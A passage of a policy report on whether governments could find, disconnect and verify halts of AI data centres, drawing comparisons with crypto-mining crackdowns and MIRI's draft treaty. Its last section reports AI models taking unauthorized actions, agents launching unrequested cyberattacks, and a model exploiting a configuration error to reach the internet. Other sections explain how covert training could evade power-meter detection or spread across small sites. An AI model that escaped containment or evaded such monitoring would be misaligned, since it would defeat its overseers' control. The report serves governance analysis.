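The commission had trouble carrying out even this limited stop. In October two campaign groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, noticed that some construction permits for data centres were still going through. The commission suspended those permits, switched off its automated filing system and required paper applications that staff would read, as La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports. An order to stop approvals works only if officials know every way a project can get one. Sichuan had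 a similar problem with private power lines, although that one was much harder to fix.

Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. Later that month, while he was still in office, the environmental commission resumed its reviews. It then issued an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to a Politico story relayed by FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

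FOX 7 Austin reports that ERCOT had finished the audit, but La Nación reports only that ERCOT had finished collecting information on local effects. ERCOT planned to present its full findings on 10 December. Ending the permit halt did not by itself lift the August pause on grid connections, and Hinojosa could stop permits again when she takes office in January 2027.

### Local pauses and existing sites

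At least 100 local governments had approved their own moratoria by late July 2026, and at least 15 states had considered one, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium before New York's did, but the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt one project with strong local support.

The Energy Mag traces the local resistance partly to earlier disputes over Bitcoin farms, which did not always bring communities the jobs and tax revenue they had promised. In Plattsburgh, for example, the council passed a law in June 2026 regulating mining farms and large data centres together. A second law, introduced in August, would pause new sites of both kinds, including AI computing, while the city reviews its zoning. The council was due to vote on it on 15 October (WAMC's *Plattsburgh Common Council considering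 temporary moratorium on “certain high energy use facilities”* (2026)), but it's unclear whether it passed.

The table compares the state measures with three local ones. The local details come from WHQR's *Charlotte extends its data center moratorium for 11 months* (2026), FOX 5 Atlanta's *Marietta extends data center moratorium through 2027* (2026) and Guerra's *Hudson Valley residents dissatisfied with data center moratorium* (2026).

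| Place | What officials stopped | What could go ahead | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State | State environmental permits for sites of 50 MW or more | Running sites, completed applications, local permits | When the impact study is complete |
| Texas | Grid connections from August 2026, environmental permits from September | Running sites | Permits resumed in November 2026 |
| Charlotte, North Carolina | New permits | Sites with permits | 18 October 2027 |
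| Marietta, Georgia | New applications | Not specified | 31 December 2027 |
| Orangetown, New York | New projects | A second DataBank centre already before the planning board | Not specified |

Temporary pauses tend to get longer. Charlotte's first pause lasted 150 days and Marietta's lasted six months, and both councils then voted unanimously for a longer one. Marietta's council had earlier considered lifting its restrictions. Charlotte extended its pause partly because it lacked the power to do much else. North Carolina law forbids local governments from tightening the zoning of a piece of land, so the council is waiting for the state legislature to change the law.

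Existing sites are harder to regulate when their owners want to use them differently. In North Tonawanda, near Buffalo, a company has proposed turning a cryptocurrency mining site into an AI data centre. The council extended its moratorium by a year while it studied the plan, but Mayor Austin Tylec described the site as "grandfathered", meaning it can keep a use that was lawful before the rules changed (WKBW's *North Tonawanda approves one-year moratorium extension amid AI facility concerns*). If that protection also covers AI computing, developers could use old mining sites to avoid a moratorium.

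The town has struggled to control the site even as a mining farm. Neighbours have complained about its noise for five years. The police chief said he had written eight citations and that the courts were still dealing with the first, from a year earlier.

### Whether a pause can replace oversight

Brookings, a research institute in Washington, argues that moratoria are no substitute for overseeing data centres. A pause may temporarily calm local opposition, but it does nothing about projects already under way. When it ends, residents will know no more about a site's water and power use unless officials have used the time to find out. Brookings prefers reporting requirements, agreements that benefit the host community, and protection for other customers' electricity bills.

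On 21 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed seven laws on data centres, none of which imposes a general moratorium. One requires operators to report their electricity and water use to the state, and others direct regulators to design rates that keep data centres' costs off household bills (Mondaq's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework For Data Centers* (2026)). Unlike a moratorium on new permits, reporting rules can apply to sites that are already running. But regulators still have to write many of the details, and developers can keep applying in the meantime.

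That delay is the best argument for a pause. A site that opens before new rules take effect often avoids them, as Greenidge did with the mining law and DataBank's project did with Orangetown's moratorium. If New York had kept processing applications while it wrote its standards, the 30 pending projects might have won approval under the old standards. The environmental group Earthjustice (2026) supports Hochul's order on these grounds but calls it "just a start" and wants binding rules to follow, including special electricity rates for data centres.

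Hochul's Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, replied that she could have brought everyone together to settle the rules without turning the industry away. But companies may be less willing to cooperate if they can get their permits anyway. In Texas, 93% of the 465 projects that ERCOT questioned had answered by 5 November, while the pause was still in effect. The pause probably helped, although the projects might have answered an ordinary legal demand without a pause.

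Texas's next steps support Brookings's view. The state's environmental commission resumed issuing permits before ERCOT had published its audit findings, so residents couldn't see the findings or how they would affect decisions. Plattsburgh's first moratorium worked better because the council used it to write rules and adopted them before letting new miners in.

Both sides mainly want data centres to pay for their electricity and do less harm to their neighbours. A developer could satisfy most of these demands and still run any AI model it liked. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would go further by pausing large AI data centres until Congress passes comprehensive legislation on AI itself, but Brookings reports that the bill has attracted relatively little support.

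## Finding and disconnecting AI data centres compared with mining farms

The moratoria in New York and Texas did not affect data centres that were already running. To shut one down, an authority would have to find the site, identify its owner, cut the power and confirm that the machines had stopped, as governments tried to do with mining farms. The largest AI sites and their owners would be much easier to find than hidden mining farms. Cutting the power and confirming the shutdown would be harder, because data centres can generate their own electricity and AI has no equivalent of Bitcoin's hashrate.

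### A few very large targets

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, uses satellite images and public documents to estimate the size of AI data centres. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first for November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of computing equipment. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is second. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Colossus 2 held roughly 770,000 GPUs in July.

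The table compares the three largest sites with earlier mining targets. The Malaysian and Heishui figures assume 3 kW per machine.

| Target | Power | Equivalent in average Malaysian raids |
|---|---|---|
| Average Malaysian raid (25 machines) | 0.075 MW | 1 |
| Kazakhstan's raids of February 2022 | 202 MW | 2,700 |
| Warehouse in Heishui, Sichuan | Up to 240 MW | 3,200 |
| OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 11,000 |
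| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 12,600 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 13,800 |

Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Even if New Carlisle's capacity is at the low end of that range, it would take nearly 10,000 raids on mining farms to disconnect as much power. The figures are for capacity, so actual use may be lower. Together the three AI sites have about 2.8 GW of capacity, nearly as much power as hidden mining may use in all of China.

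Malaysia's mining farms are an extreme comparison because they are so small. The Heishui warehouse is a closer match for a large AI site, and Sichuan officials could close it quickly because they already knew where it was.

### Finding the sites

AI data centres give off so much heat that most have cooling units outside the building or on the roof, where satellites can photograph the fans. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, these units, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. When Epoch's researchers knew only that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for newly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

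Epoch also estimates a site's capacity from its cooling equipment. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two large fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. But at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Developers also file documents that identify their sites. In the United States, they normally need an air permit for diesel backup generators, and the applications often give the address, the owner and the building plans. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites in Epoch's database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. In Johor, by contrast, miners opened a farm and lost it to the police within about a month.

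Grid companies know about large sites too, because each needs a big connection. A presentation in the *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026) of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, lists 22,909 MW of large customers in the Texas grid operator's connection process, including data centres and miners. Of that, 5,728 MW is already running. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) proposes to register large computing sites as a class of their own. Many miners in Kazakhstan stayed off the country's register, but the operator of a 1 GW data centre could hardly do the same.

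Smaller sites are much easier to miss. Epoch estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval 30–78%). The database concentrates on sites of 100 MW or more, and Epoch often has fewer permits to consult for sites outside the United States. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external cooling, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) warns that images and addresses also go out of date.

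A government could fill some of these gaps with utility records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, adds that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large sites are.

But a company can train a capable model at a site well below 100 MW. Meta used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B. At about 1.2 kW per chip, the ratio at Colossus 2, those chips would have needed about 20 MW, not much more than the average for the farms that Kazakhstan's inspectors shut down. The newest models probably need far larger sites, since the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes growing success in spreading training over many smaller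 clusters. If that continues, inspectors could face a search more like Malaysia's.

### Owners, tenants and chips

The owner of a large AI site is usually on public record, but the company using it may not be. For example, SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, while Anthropic uses it. Epoch says such arrangements are often secret. Officials need to know only the owner to close a whole building, but to stop one company's training they would also need to know which sites it rents and how much of each it uses, because a data centre can run many customers' work at once.

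AI hardware is also worth far more per kilowatt than mining hardware. Epoch estimates that servers and networking for AI data centres cost $26 billion per gigawatt, or $26,000 per kW, while a seized 3 kW mining machine worth $1,200 comes to $400 per kW. Malaysian miners can earn back the value of their seized machines within months, but few companies could treat the loss of a large AI site as a routine cost.

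Chip sales are another way to find AI data centres, because a few companies, including Nvidia, Google and Amazon, design most of the world's AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes following the chips through a documented chain of custody. Bitcoin ASICs also come from a few manufacturers, but governments have mostly looked for mining farms through electricity records and tip-offs. Tracking ASIC sales might have helped, although owners can resell the machines or ship them through other countries.

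### Power that does not come from the grid

When a mining farm loses its electricity, its machines stop. But a data centre has batteries that take over when the grid voltage drops too far, and backup generators for longer interruptions (*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, 2026).

In two accidents in the United States, grid faults led data centres to switch to backup power on a large scale. On 10 July 2024 a failed part on a transmission line caused six brief faults in 82 seconds. Nearby data centres moved about 1,500 MW of demand to their own backup systems, according to NS Energy's *NERC on Data Centres and Grid Voltage Disturbances*. No utility equipment had disconnected them. On 22 July 2026 a line failure in northern Virginia caused data centres there to do the same (Shafaqna English's *Sudden power outage at Virginia data centers* (2026)), and the grid lost more than 3 GW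 of demand (Owens (2026), *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*).

In both cases, demand on the grid fell within seconds as the data centres switched to their own power. Kuwait's electricity ministry could measure the success of its raids by the fall in demand at transformer stations, because miners without grid power had to stop. At an AI data centre, the same fall might mean only that the generators had started.

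Officials could stop diesel deliveries and wait for a site's fuel to run out. They might not need to wait at the largest AI sites. Epoch finds that backup generators there increasingly supply much less power than the sites use at peak, so without the grid such a site would have to switch off at least some of its machines.

A site with its own power station could keep running for much longer. Colossus 2 gets electricity from a gas plant about 1.5 km away in Southaven, Mississippi. By August 2026 the plant had 69 turbines totalling 1,771 MW, according to Gauld and colleagues. With Epoch's standard allowance for cooling and other overheads, the data centre would need about 1,320 MW at full load. The turbines could therefore supply it without the grid if enough of them were working.

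To shut down such a site, an authority would have to stop the turbines or their gas supply. The turbines would be easier to find than a private line from a small dam in Sichuan, but Southaven is in a different state from the data centre, so an order from Tennessee alone might not apply to them. Legal disputes could also cause long delays, as they did with Greenidge's gas plant in New York.

Satellites can sometimes detect whether the turbines are running. Gauld and colleagues used a NASA instrument to measure nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from burning gas, and first detected a plume from the Southaven plant in December 2025. After February 2026, the plant's emissions of nitrogen oxides averaged 870 kg an hour, about 19 times the level its permit implied for 41 turbines with pollution controls. The satellite method would not have detected emissions at the permitted level, so it could confirm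 a shutdown only at a plant with high emissions. Confirmation would also be slow, because the method averages observations over two weeks.

### Losing a gigawatt at once

Suddenly disconnecting a very large data centre can disturb the grid, because generators briefly supply too much power and frequency and voltage rise. Grid operators have long planned for losing a large power station, but much less for losing a customer of that size.

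The 2024 incident was manageable. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, compared with the normal 60 Hz, and voltage rose to 7% above nominal. Operators had to switch off some grid equipment to bring the voltage down. The 2026 incident was about twice as large and affected voltage as far away as Chicago.

A single shutdown order could cause a loss on this scale. New Carlisle needs about 1,240 MW if cooling and other overheads add 20%, Epoch's usual assumption for large cloud companies. This is slightly less than the grid lost in 2024. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which Epoch expects to reach 2,263 MW in 2028, would need about 2,700 MW with the same overheads, close to the loss in 2026. Disconnecting several sites at once would be riskier.

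This is a good reason to shut sites down in stages. Both accidents happened without warning, whereas a planned shutdown would give operators time to reduce generation as demand fell. Sichuan gave its 26 mining sites two days, but two hours might be enough for a data centre if the owner cooperated.

Grid operators know too little about how data centres behave. Of the 33,282 MW of data-centre demand that NERC examined, computer models could not predict how about 77% would respond to a disturbance (SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*). In May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, which told grid companies to address the risks.

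Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, expects mandatory rules soon on "ride-through", the ability to stay connected during a brief fault. In November, NERC and PJM, which runs the largest US grid, each submitted proposals to the federal energy regulator (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The proposals are meant to keep the grid stable, but better records and instruments at these sites could also help officials plan a safe shutdown.

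### Telling training from other computing

A government might want to stop companies from training new AI models while letting people continue to use existing ones, but ordinary electricity meters can't show which of the two a data centre is doing. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training can keep thousands of chips near full power for days or months, so hourly readings look like those of any large, steady factory. They would also look like those of a mining farm. Power use varies more when a data centre is serving users, because it depends on the number of requests and the work each one takes. But a data centre may train models and serve users at the same time, alongside other cloud computing.

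More frequent power readings can show the fluctuations that AI training causes. Thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that Meta saw swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3.1 405B.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that looks for this rhythm in a whole site's electricity use. In simulations, it needed five minutes of data to detect at least 96% of training runs that nobody was trying to hide. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, far more than a utility needs for billing.

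At the 1% false-alarm rate in this test, a site that only served users would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined a full day's data in a stricter test, which falsely flagged only about one simulated site in 700. The best disguise they found still evaded that test in 13% of runs, but training an equally good model under that disguise took 93% more computing.

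These results come from simulated data, and Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the method at a real data centre. Other workloads with a regular rhythm can also trigger it, so an alarm would be a reason to inspect a site, not proof of training. A large battery system could smooth out the signal, and some sites may install one anyway to protect the grid. Inspectors would then need a meter between the battery and the chips.

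### No public total

Anyone can estimate Bitcoin's total hashrate from its blocks, but AI training leaves no comparable public record. A company can keep a new model secret, and outsiders cannot calculate how much training took place worldwide in a given week.

Epoch's database is the nearest substitute, but it is much less precise. Its coverage is so uncertain that the highest plausible world total is 2.6 times the lowest. It also records the chips' computing capacity, not whether they are running. If a country switched off all its AI data centres overnight, no calculation like the one used for Bitcoin would reveal it, and Epoch's total would stay the same until its researchers learned of the shutdown.

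A world total would be useful because computing work can move even when the machines don't. George and colleagues point out that AI data centres may be less mobile than mining farms, but cloud companies can send work to other sites around the world. Meters at the closed site would not show where the work had gone.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests several checks that could together replace some of this missing information:

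- Inspectors could visit sites that they suspect of hiding AI chips.
- Suppliers of chips and specialised data-centre equipment could disclose their sales.
- Inspectors could compare a building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites.
- Cameras could show whether anyone removed or tampered with chips.
- Satellites could look for undeclared sites, including in infrared.
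- Employees could report secret projects through whistleblower programmes.

Power meters could add to these checks, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that power readings alone put only a weak limit on the total amount of computing.

Most of these methods apply to one site or shipment at a time, so they can't show that the list of sites is complete. Hashrate measures total mining without such a list, because it includes every machine that is mining. Chip records could provide a similar overall check for AI. If inspectors knew how many AI chips manufacturers had sold and could find nearly all of them, the number still missing would limit how much hidden capacity could exist. The draft treaty takes this approach by requiring countries to gather their chips in declared, monitored sites. Its success would depend on good records of the chips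 already sold.

### Mining sites that become AI sites

Some mining companies now rent space and power to AI companies, partly because mining has become less profitable. In December 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Rout Squeezes Bitcoin Miners as AI Pivot Gains Urgency* reported that earnings per unit of hashrate had recently hit a record low, and that most of the publicly traded miners in one industry survey were spending more than they earned. The Energy Mag links to a report that the mining company Riot is expanding into AI data centres in Texas on the basis of a deal with the chip designer AMD.

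The most valuable thing a miner can offer an AI developer is a large grid connection that already works. In Texas, where the queue for new connections is long, that could save the developer years. The miner's ASICs are no use for AI, so the developer would still have to buy computing hardware, which Epoch estimates accounts for $26 billion of the $38 billion that a 1 GW data centre typically costs. A basic mining building may also need new cooling and backup power.

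Utilities will already have records of mining farms, but they may not be able to tell from electricity use when a farm switches to AI, because mining and AI training both produce a high, steady load. New cooling units and generators in satellite images would be a better sign.

Converting a mining farm into an AI data centre can also make the site harder to switch off. Miners often shut down when demand on the grid peaks, and some take part in programmes that reward them for it. The Energy Mag notes that AI data centres are much less suited to this because they do continuous work. After conversion, a site that used to stop whenever the grid was short of power could have enough batteries and generators to keep running.

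The owner may sell the ASICs to another miner or store them. If the machines stay off, Bitcoin's hashrate falls, even though the original site may use as much electricity as before.

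## Why halting frontier AI training is a different goal from banning mining

A mining ban can succeed even if some miners keep running. In Kuwait, the electricity load in Al-Wafrah fell by more than half, which relieved the grid enough regardless of who was still mining there. But a government that wants to halt frontier training runs, the months-long computations on thousands of linked chips that produce the most capable AI models, may fail if a single capable developer continues.

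The mining crackdowns may make an AI shutdown look easier than it would be, because AI is worth more to companies and governments than mining, its chips have many lawful uses, people can copy finished models abroad, and large developers can afford long court cases. On the other hand, a frontier training run needs thousands of chips, scarce staff and months of steady operation, while a single mining machine can earn money almost anywhere.

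### When one project is enough

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper by the Technical Governance Team at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until they can do so safely. The team argues that a halt must cover every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

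China's mining ban reduced the country's electricity use even though part of the industry moved to the United States. If AI training moved abroad in the same way, it could defeat the purpose of a halt, because a dangerous model could cause harm far beyond the country where a company trained it.

However, how much one surviving project matters depends on the aim. If the aim is to gain time for safety research, a partial halt can still help. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, does not propose a halt, but he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Every capable project has to stop only if the aim is to prevent superintelligence altogether.

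A project that could catch up with the frontier might still be unable to push it much further. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a later essay in which Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks the lead is larger if measured by how soon China could advance the frontier itself. Copying a rival's results is usually easier than getting them first, so Amodei's estimate may be too pessimistic about a pause by one country.

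### What a surviving fifth could do

In January 2022, hidden miners in China still had about a fifth of the world's hashrate. Suppose a halt left the same share of AI computing power running, and one developer could use all of it. A training run takes a fixed number of calculations, so:

time needed = original time / surviving share

A run that used to take three months would take 15. Better algorithms would then shorten it. According to the historical trend that MIRI's team cites, the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of capability falls 3-fold each year. The time it takes for better algorithms to make up for the lost chips is:

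years = ln(1 / surviving share) / ln(yearly improvement)

If a fifth survives, this is ln 5 / ln 3, or about 1.5 years. If algorithms improved 6-fold a year, it would be about 0.9 years. The 6-fold rate is hypothetical, but Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The table also includes a slower rate, in case a halt held back research.

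| Share of computing power left | Run takes | Years to offset at 1.5-fold a year | At 3-fold | At 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times as long | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 5 times as long | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 10 times as long | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 100 times as long | 11.4 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

The table shows how long the remaining computing power would take to match what the full capacity could do on the day of the halt. At the historical rate, that would be only about four years if 99% of the world's computing power were removed. Without a halt, the frontier would have moved much further in the same time, because developers would have had both the better algorithms and all the chips.

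A developer with a fifth of the chips could start the slow run at once and finish in 15 months, instead of waiting 1.5 years to start.

The calculation depends on five assumptions, and any of them could be wrong:

- **The original run used all the computing power.** If it used only a tenth of the world's chips, the surviving fifth could complete it at full speed.
- **One developer can pool all the surviving chips.** If 20 owners each held an equal part of that fifth and refused to cooperate, each would have 1% of the original total, and the run would take 100 times as long.
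- **Algorithms keep improving.** Researchers need chips for their experiments, and a halt might also ban some of the research. But progress can also come in jumps. MIRI's team cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed 7.2-fold, about two years of ordinary progress.
- **The number of chips stays the same.** Chips fail, and hidden owners might struggle to replace them. Smugglers could also bring in new ones.
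- **The survivors need only match today's models.** Nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would take. If it took ten times as much as the largest run before the halt, the surviving fifth would need 50 times as long, before any help from better algorithms.

The assumption about pooling matters most, because surviving chips would probably belong to many owners in different places. Hidden miners didn't have this problem because their machines did not have to work together.

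### Training across distant sites

Developers usually spread training over many chips by giving each group of chips a copy of the model and different data to work on. After every step, the groups exchange the changes they have calculated, average them and update their copies. This requires very fast connections. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, called weights, which take up 810 GB at two bytes each. Sending that much data over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes about 65 seconds. If each step took 10 seconds of computing, the chips would spend 87% of their time waiting.

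DiLoCo, a method Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets each group take many training steps alone before exchanging data. If the groups in this example exchanged data every 500 steps, they would compute for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 65, losing only 1.3% of their time. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less effective.

Researchers have since reduced the amount of data exchanged even further. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports up to 16 times less communication than DiLoCo and up to 3,000 times less than the usual method. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies differ slightly instead of making every group agree exactly after each round. In its experiments, the chips spent much more of their time computing, training worked about as well as with DiLoCo, and the system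 handled failed connections better. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) is another attempt to make such training more robust.

This research has lawful uses, because companies are running into limits on how much power and equipment they can put in one place, so it will probably continue unless a halt covers it. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research that makes the treaty harder to verify, which could include this work.

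Although this method has worked in experiments, a developer might not be able to use it to train a frontier model in secret. With DiLoCo, each site normally needs enough memory for a whole copy of the model. Sixteen H100 chips have about 1,280 GB of memory, enough to store Llama 3.1 405B, but training a model usually takes several times more memory than storing it. The developer would need either larger sites, which are easier to detect, or a smaller model. The sites would also have to exchange large files for months, although traffic from an ordinary cloud company might hide these transfers. A hidden mining farm sends only short messages, which is why the miner Ben could make 5,000 machines look like five.

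Inspectors might still have to look for very small sites. MIRI's draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². It would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. If each H100 did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, roughly 40% of its rated speed, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴.

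Ten such clusters working together could reach it in six months. Their 160 chips would cost about $5 million at 2025 prices and draw about 190 kW, as much as 64 mining machines. Each cluster would draw only as much power as six or seven machines, fewer than inspectors find at an average Iranian farm. At this scale, hidden AI training could be as hard to find as hidden mining.

The draft deliberately sets its limit well below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times as many calculations as the limit allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as many. Ten hidden clusters would therefore produce an outdated model at first. But if algorithms kept improving 3-fold a year, a run of the same size would achieve nine times as much after two years. To keep the same control, inspectors would then have to find clusters of just two chips. MIRI's team therefore wants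 to restrict research as well as chips.

### Money, lawful uses and copies

Chinese provinces gave up mining within weeks, partly because it provided so few jobs. Governments have more reason to protect AI. Xinjiang's government offers data centres cheap power while mining is banned there. US President Donald Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

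The value of AI makes governments less likely to order a halt. Its effect on enforcement is less clear, because the owner of a large AI site has a strong reason to resist an order but also has far more to lose than a small miner does by disobeying.

Lawful uses make a halt harder even if the company cooperates. An inspector who finds Bitcoin ASICs in a country that bans mining knows what they are for. AI chips can also do other work, such as the media rendering and real-time data analysis that George and colleagues mention. A halt would probably leave most chips running so that people could keep using existing models, as in MIRI's draft.

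Keeping the chips creates a risk that a mining ban doesn't have, because a country that left the treaty could quickly resume training on them. MIRI's team estimates that if governments had shut down the chips and their supply chain, rebuilding could take a decade or more, which would give others much more time to respond. The team still chose to keep the chips because destroying them would also end the safe uses of AI, whereas confiscating ASICs involves no such sacrifice.

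A trained model can also be copied abroad much faster than mining machines can be shipped. Bit Digital needed more than a year to move its machines out of China, but someone could send a copy of Llama 3.1 405B (810 GB) abroad in under two hours over an ordinary one-gigabit connection. The recipient could then run the model on far fewer chips than its developer used to train it.

A copied model does not come with the chips to train its successor, so copying would undermine a halt mainly if the existing models were already dangerous, or good enough at research to speed up the development of the next ones. In either case, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how companies train them. MIRI's team gives this as a reason to stop before such models exist.

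Legal challenges would probably cause delays too. Greenidge's permit dispute with New York lasted more than three years, and a large AI developer could afford a longer one. A law written specifically to halt frontier training might leave less room for such disputes than existing rules on air pollution did.

AI companies do not oppose every restriction. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei wants regulators to be able to block the training of very capable models that lack adequate safeguards. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that powerful AI has great benefits, that companies can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Developers who share his view might support a law that slowed them down but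 fight one that stopped them.

### Why a frontier run may be easier to stop

Small mining farms survive because each machine earns money independently, and it earns as much on a balcony as in a warehouse. If police seize half of a miner's machines, the other half keep earning. A miner who operates for three months before a raid keeps the income from those months.

A frontier developer needs thousands of chips to work together until the training run is finished. If inspectors close the site halfway through, the developer has only a partly trained model. If it saved a copy, it could continue training elsewhere, but it would need another site with thousands of chips.

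Removing chips also gives inspectors more time to find a hidden training run. Suppose they have a 10% chance of finding it each month. A three-month run would have a 73% chance of finishing before they found it. With only a fifth of the chips, the run would take 15 months, and that chance would fall to 21%. The benefit is much smaller if inspectors rarely find anything. At 0.6% a month, the share of illegal machines that Iran's inspectors seem to find, even the 15-month run would have a 91% chance of finishing.

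Staff are harder to hide than machines. A mining farm can run with a few guards, but frontier AI research needs specialists, and MIRI's team estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world have the skills. Governments could interview them and protect those who report secret projects. Tip-offs already lead authorities to most of the mining farms they find in Iran, and an employee at a secret AI project could reveal much more than a neighbour who hears a mining farm's fans.

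A large company also has legal duties that a hidden miner can ignore. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, and a false statement in its prospectus would carry legal risk. The company could hardly hide a ten-figure spending programme from its auditors and shareholders. A secret government project would face fewer such constraints.

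The mining record probably overstates how hard it would be to stop today's largest training runs, because a developer that needs a gigawatt site can't operate like a Malaysian miner. But enforcers would lose most of these advantages if a dangerous model came to need only a few hundred chips, or if developers could train one across many small sites.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026 the two companies stopped some of their own training, the closest thing so far to a real halt. OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that the coming model Astra might reach OpenAI's "critical" level of hacking ability. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. *OpenAI Is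 Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources to safety work during the pause.

On 31 August Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own. *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities because of three incidents in July. For several weeks it also stopped its riskiest reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Most of this training had resumed by the time of the announcement, but some high-risk exercises were still waiting for a manual check or better monitoring software. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety rules.

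OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped both training its most capable models and using them internally. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and some reached the live internet through flaws that the company then fixed.

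OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). No public measure like hashrate could have revealed it sooner. Earlier in the year, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed OpenAI's internal system and found weaknesses. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

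Anthropic then delayed a training run instead of interrupting one. It moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei says the delay of at least six weeks was mainly to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted it.

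Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to make future models more capable, and Amodei said the delay could grow over time (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)). Safety research is exempt from the delay.

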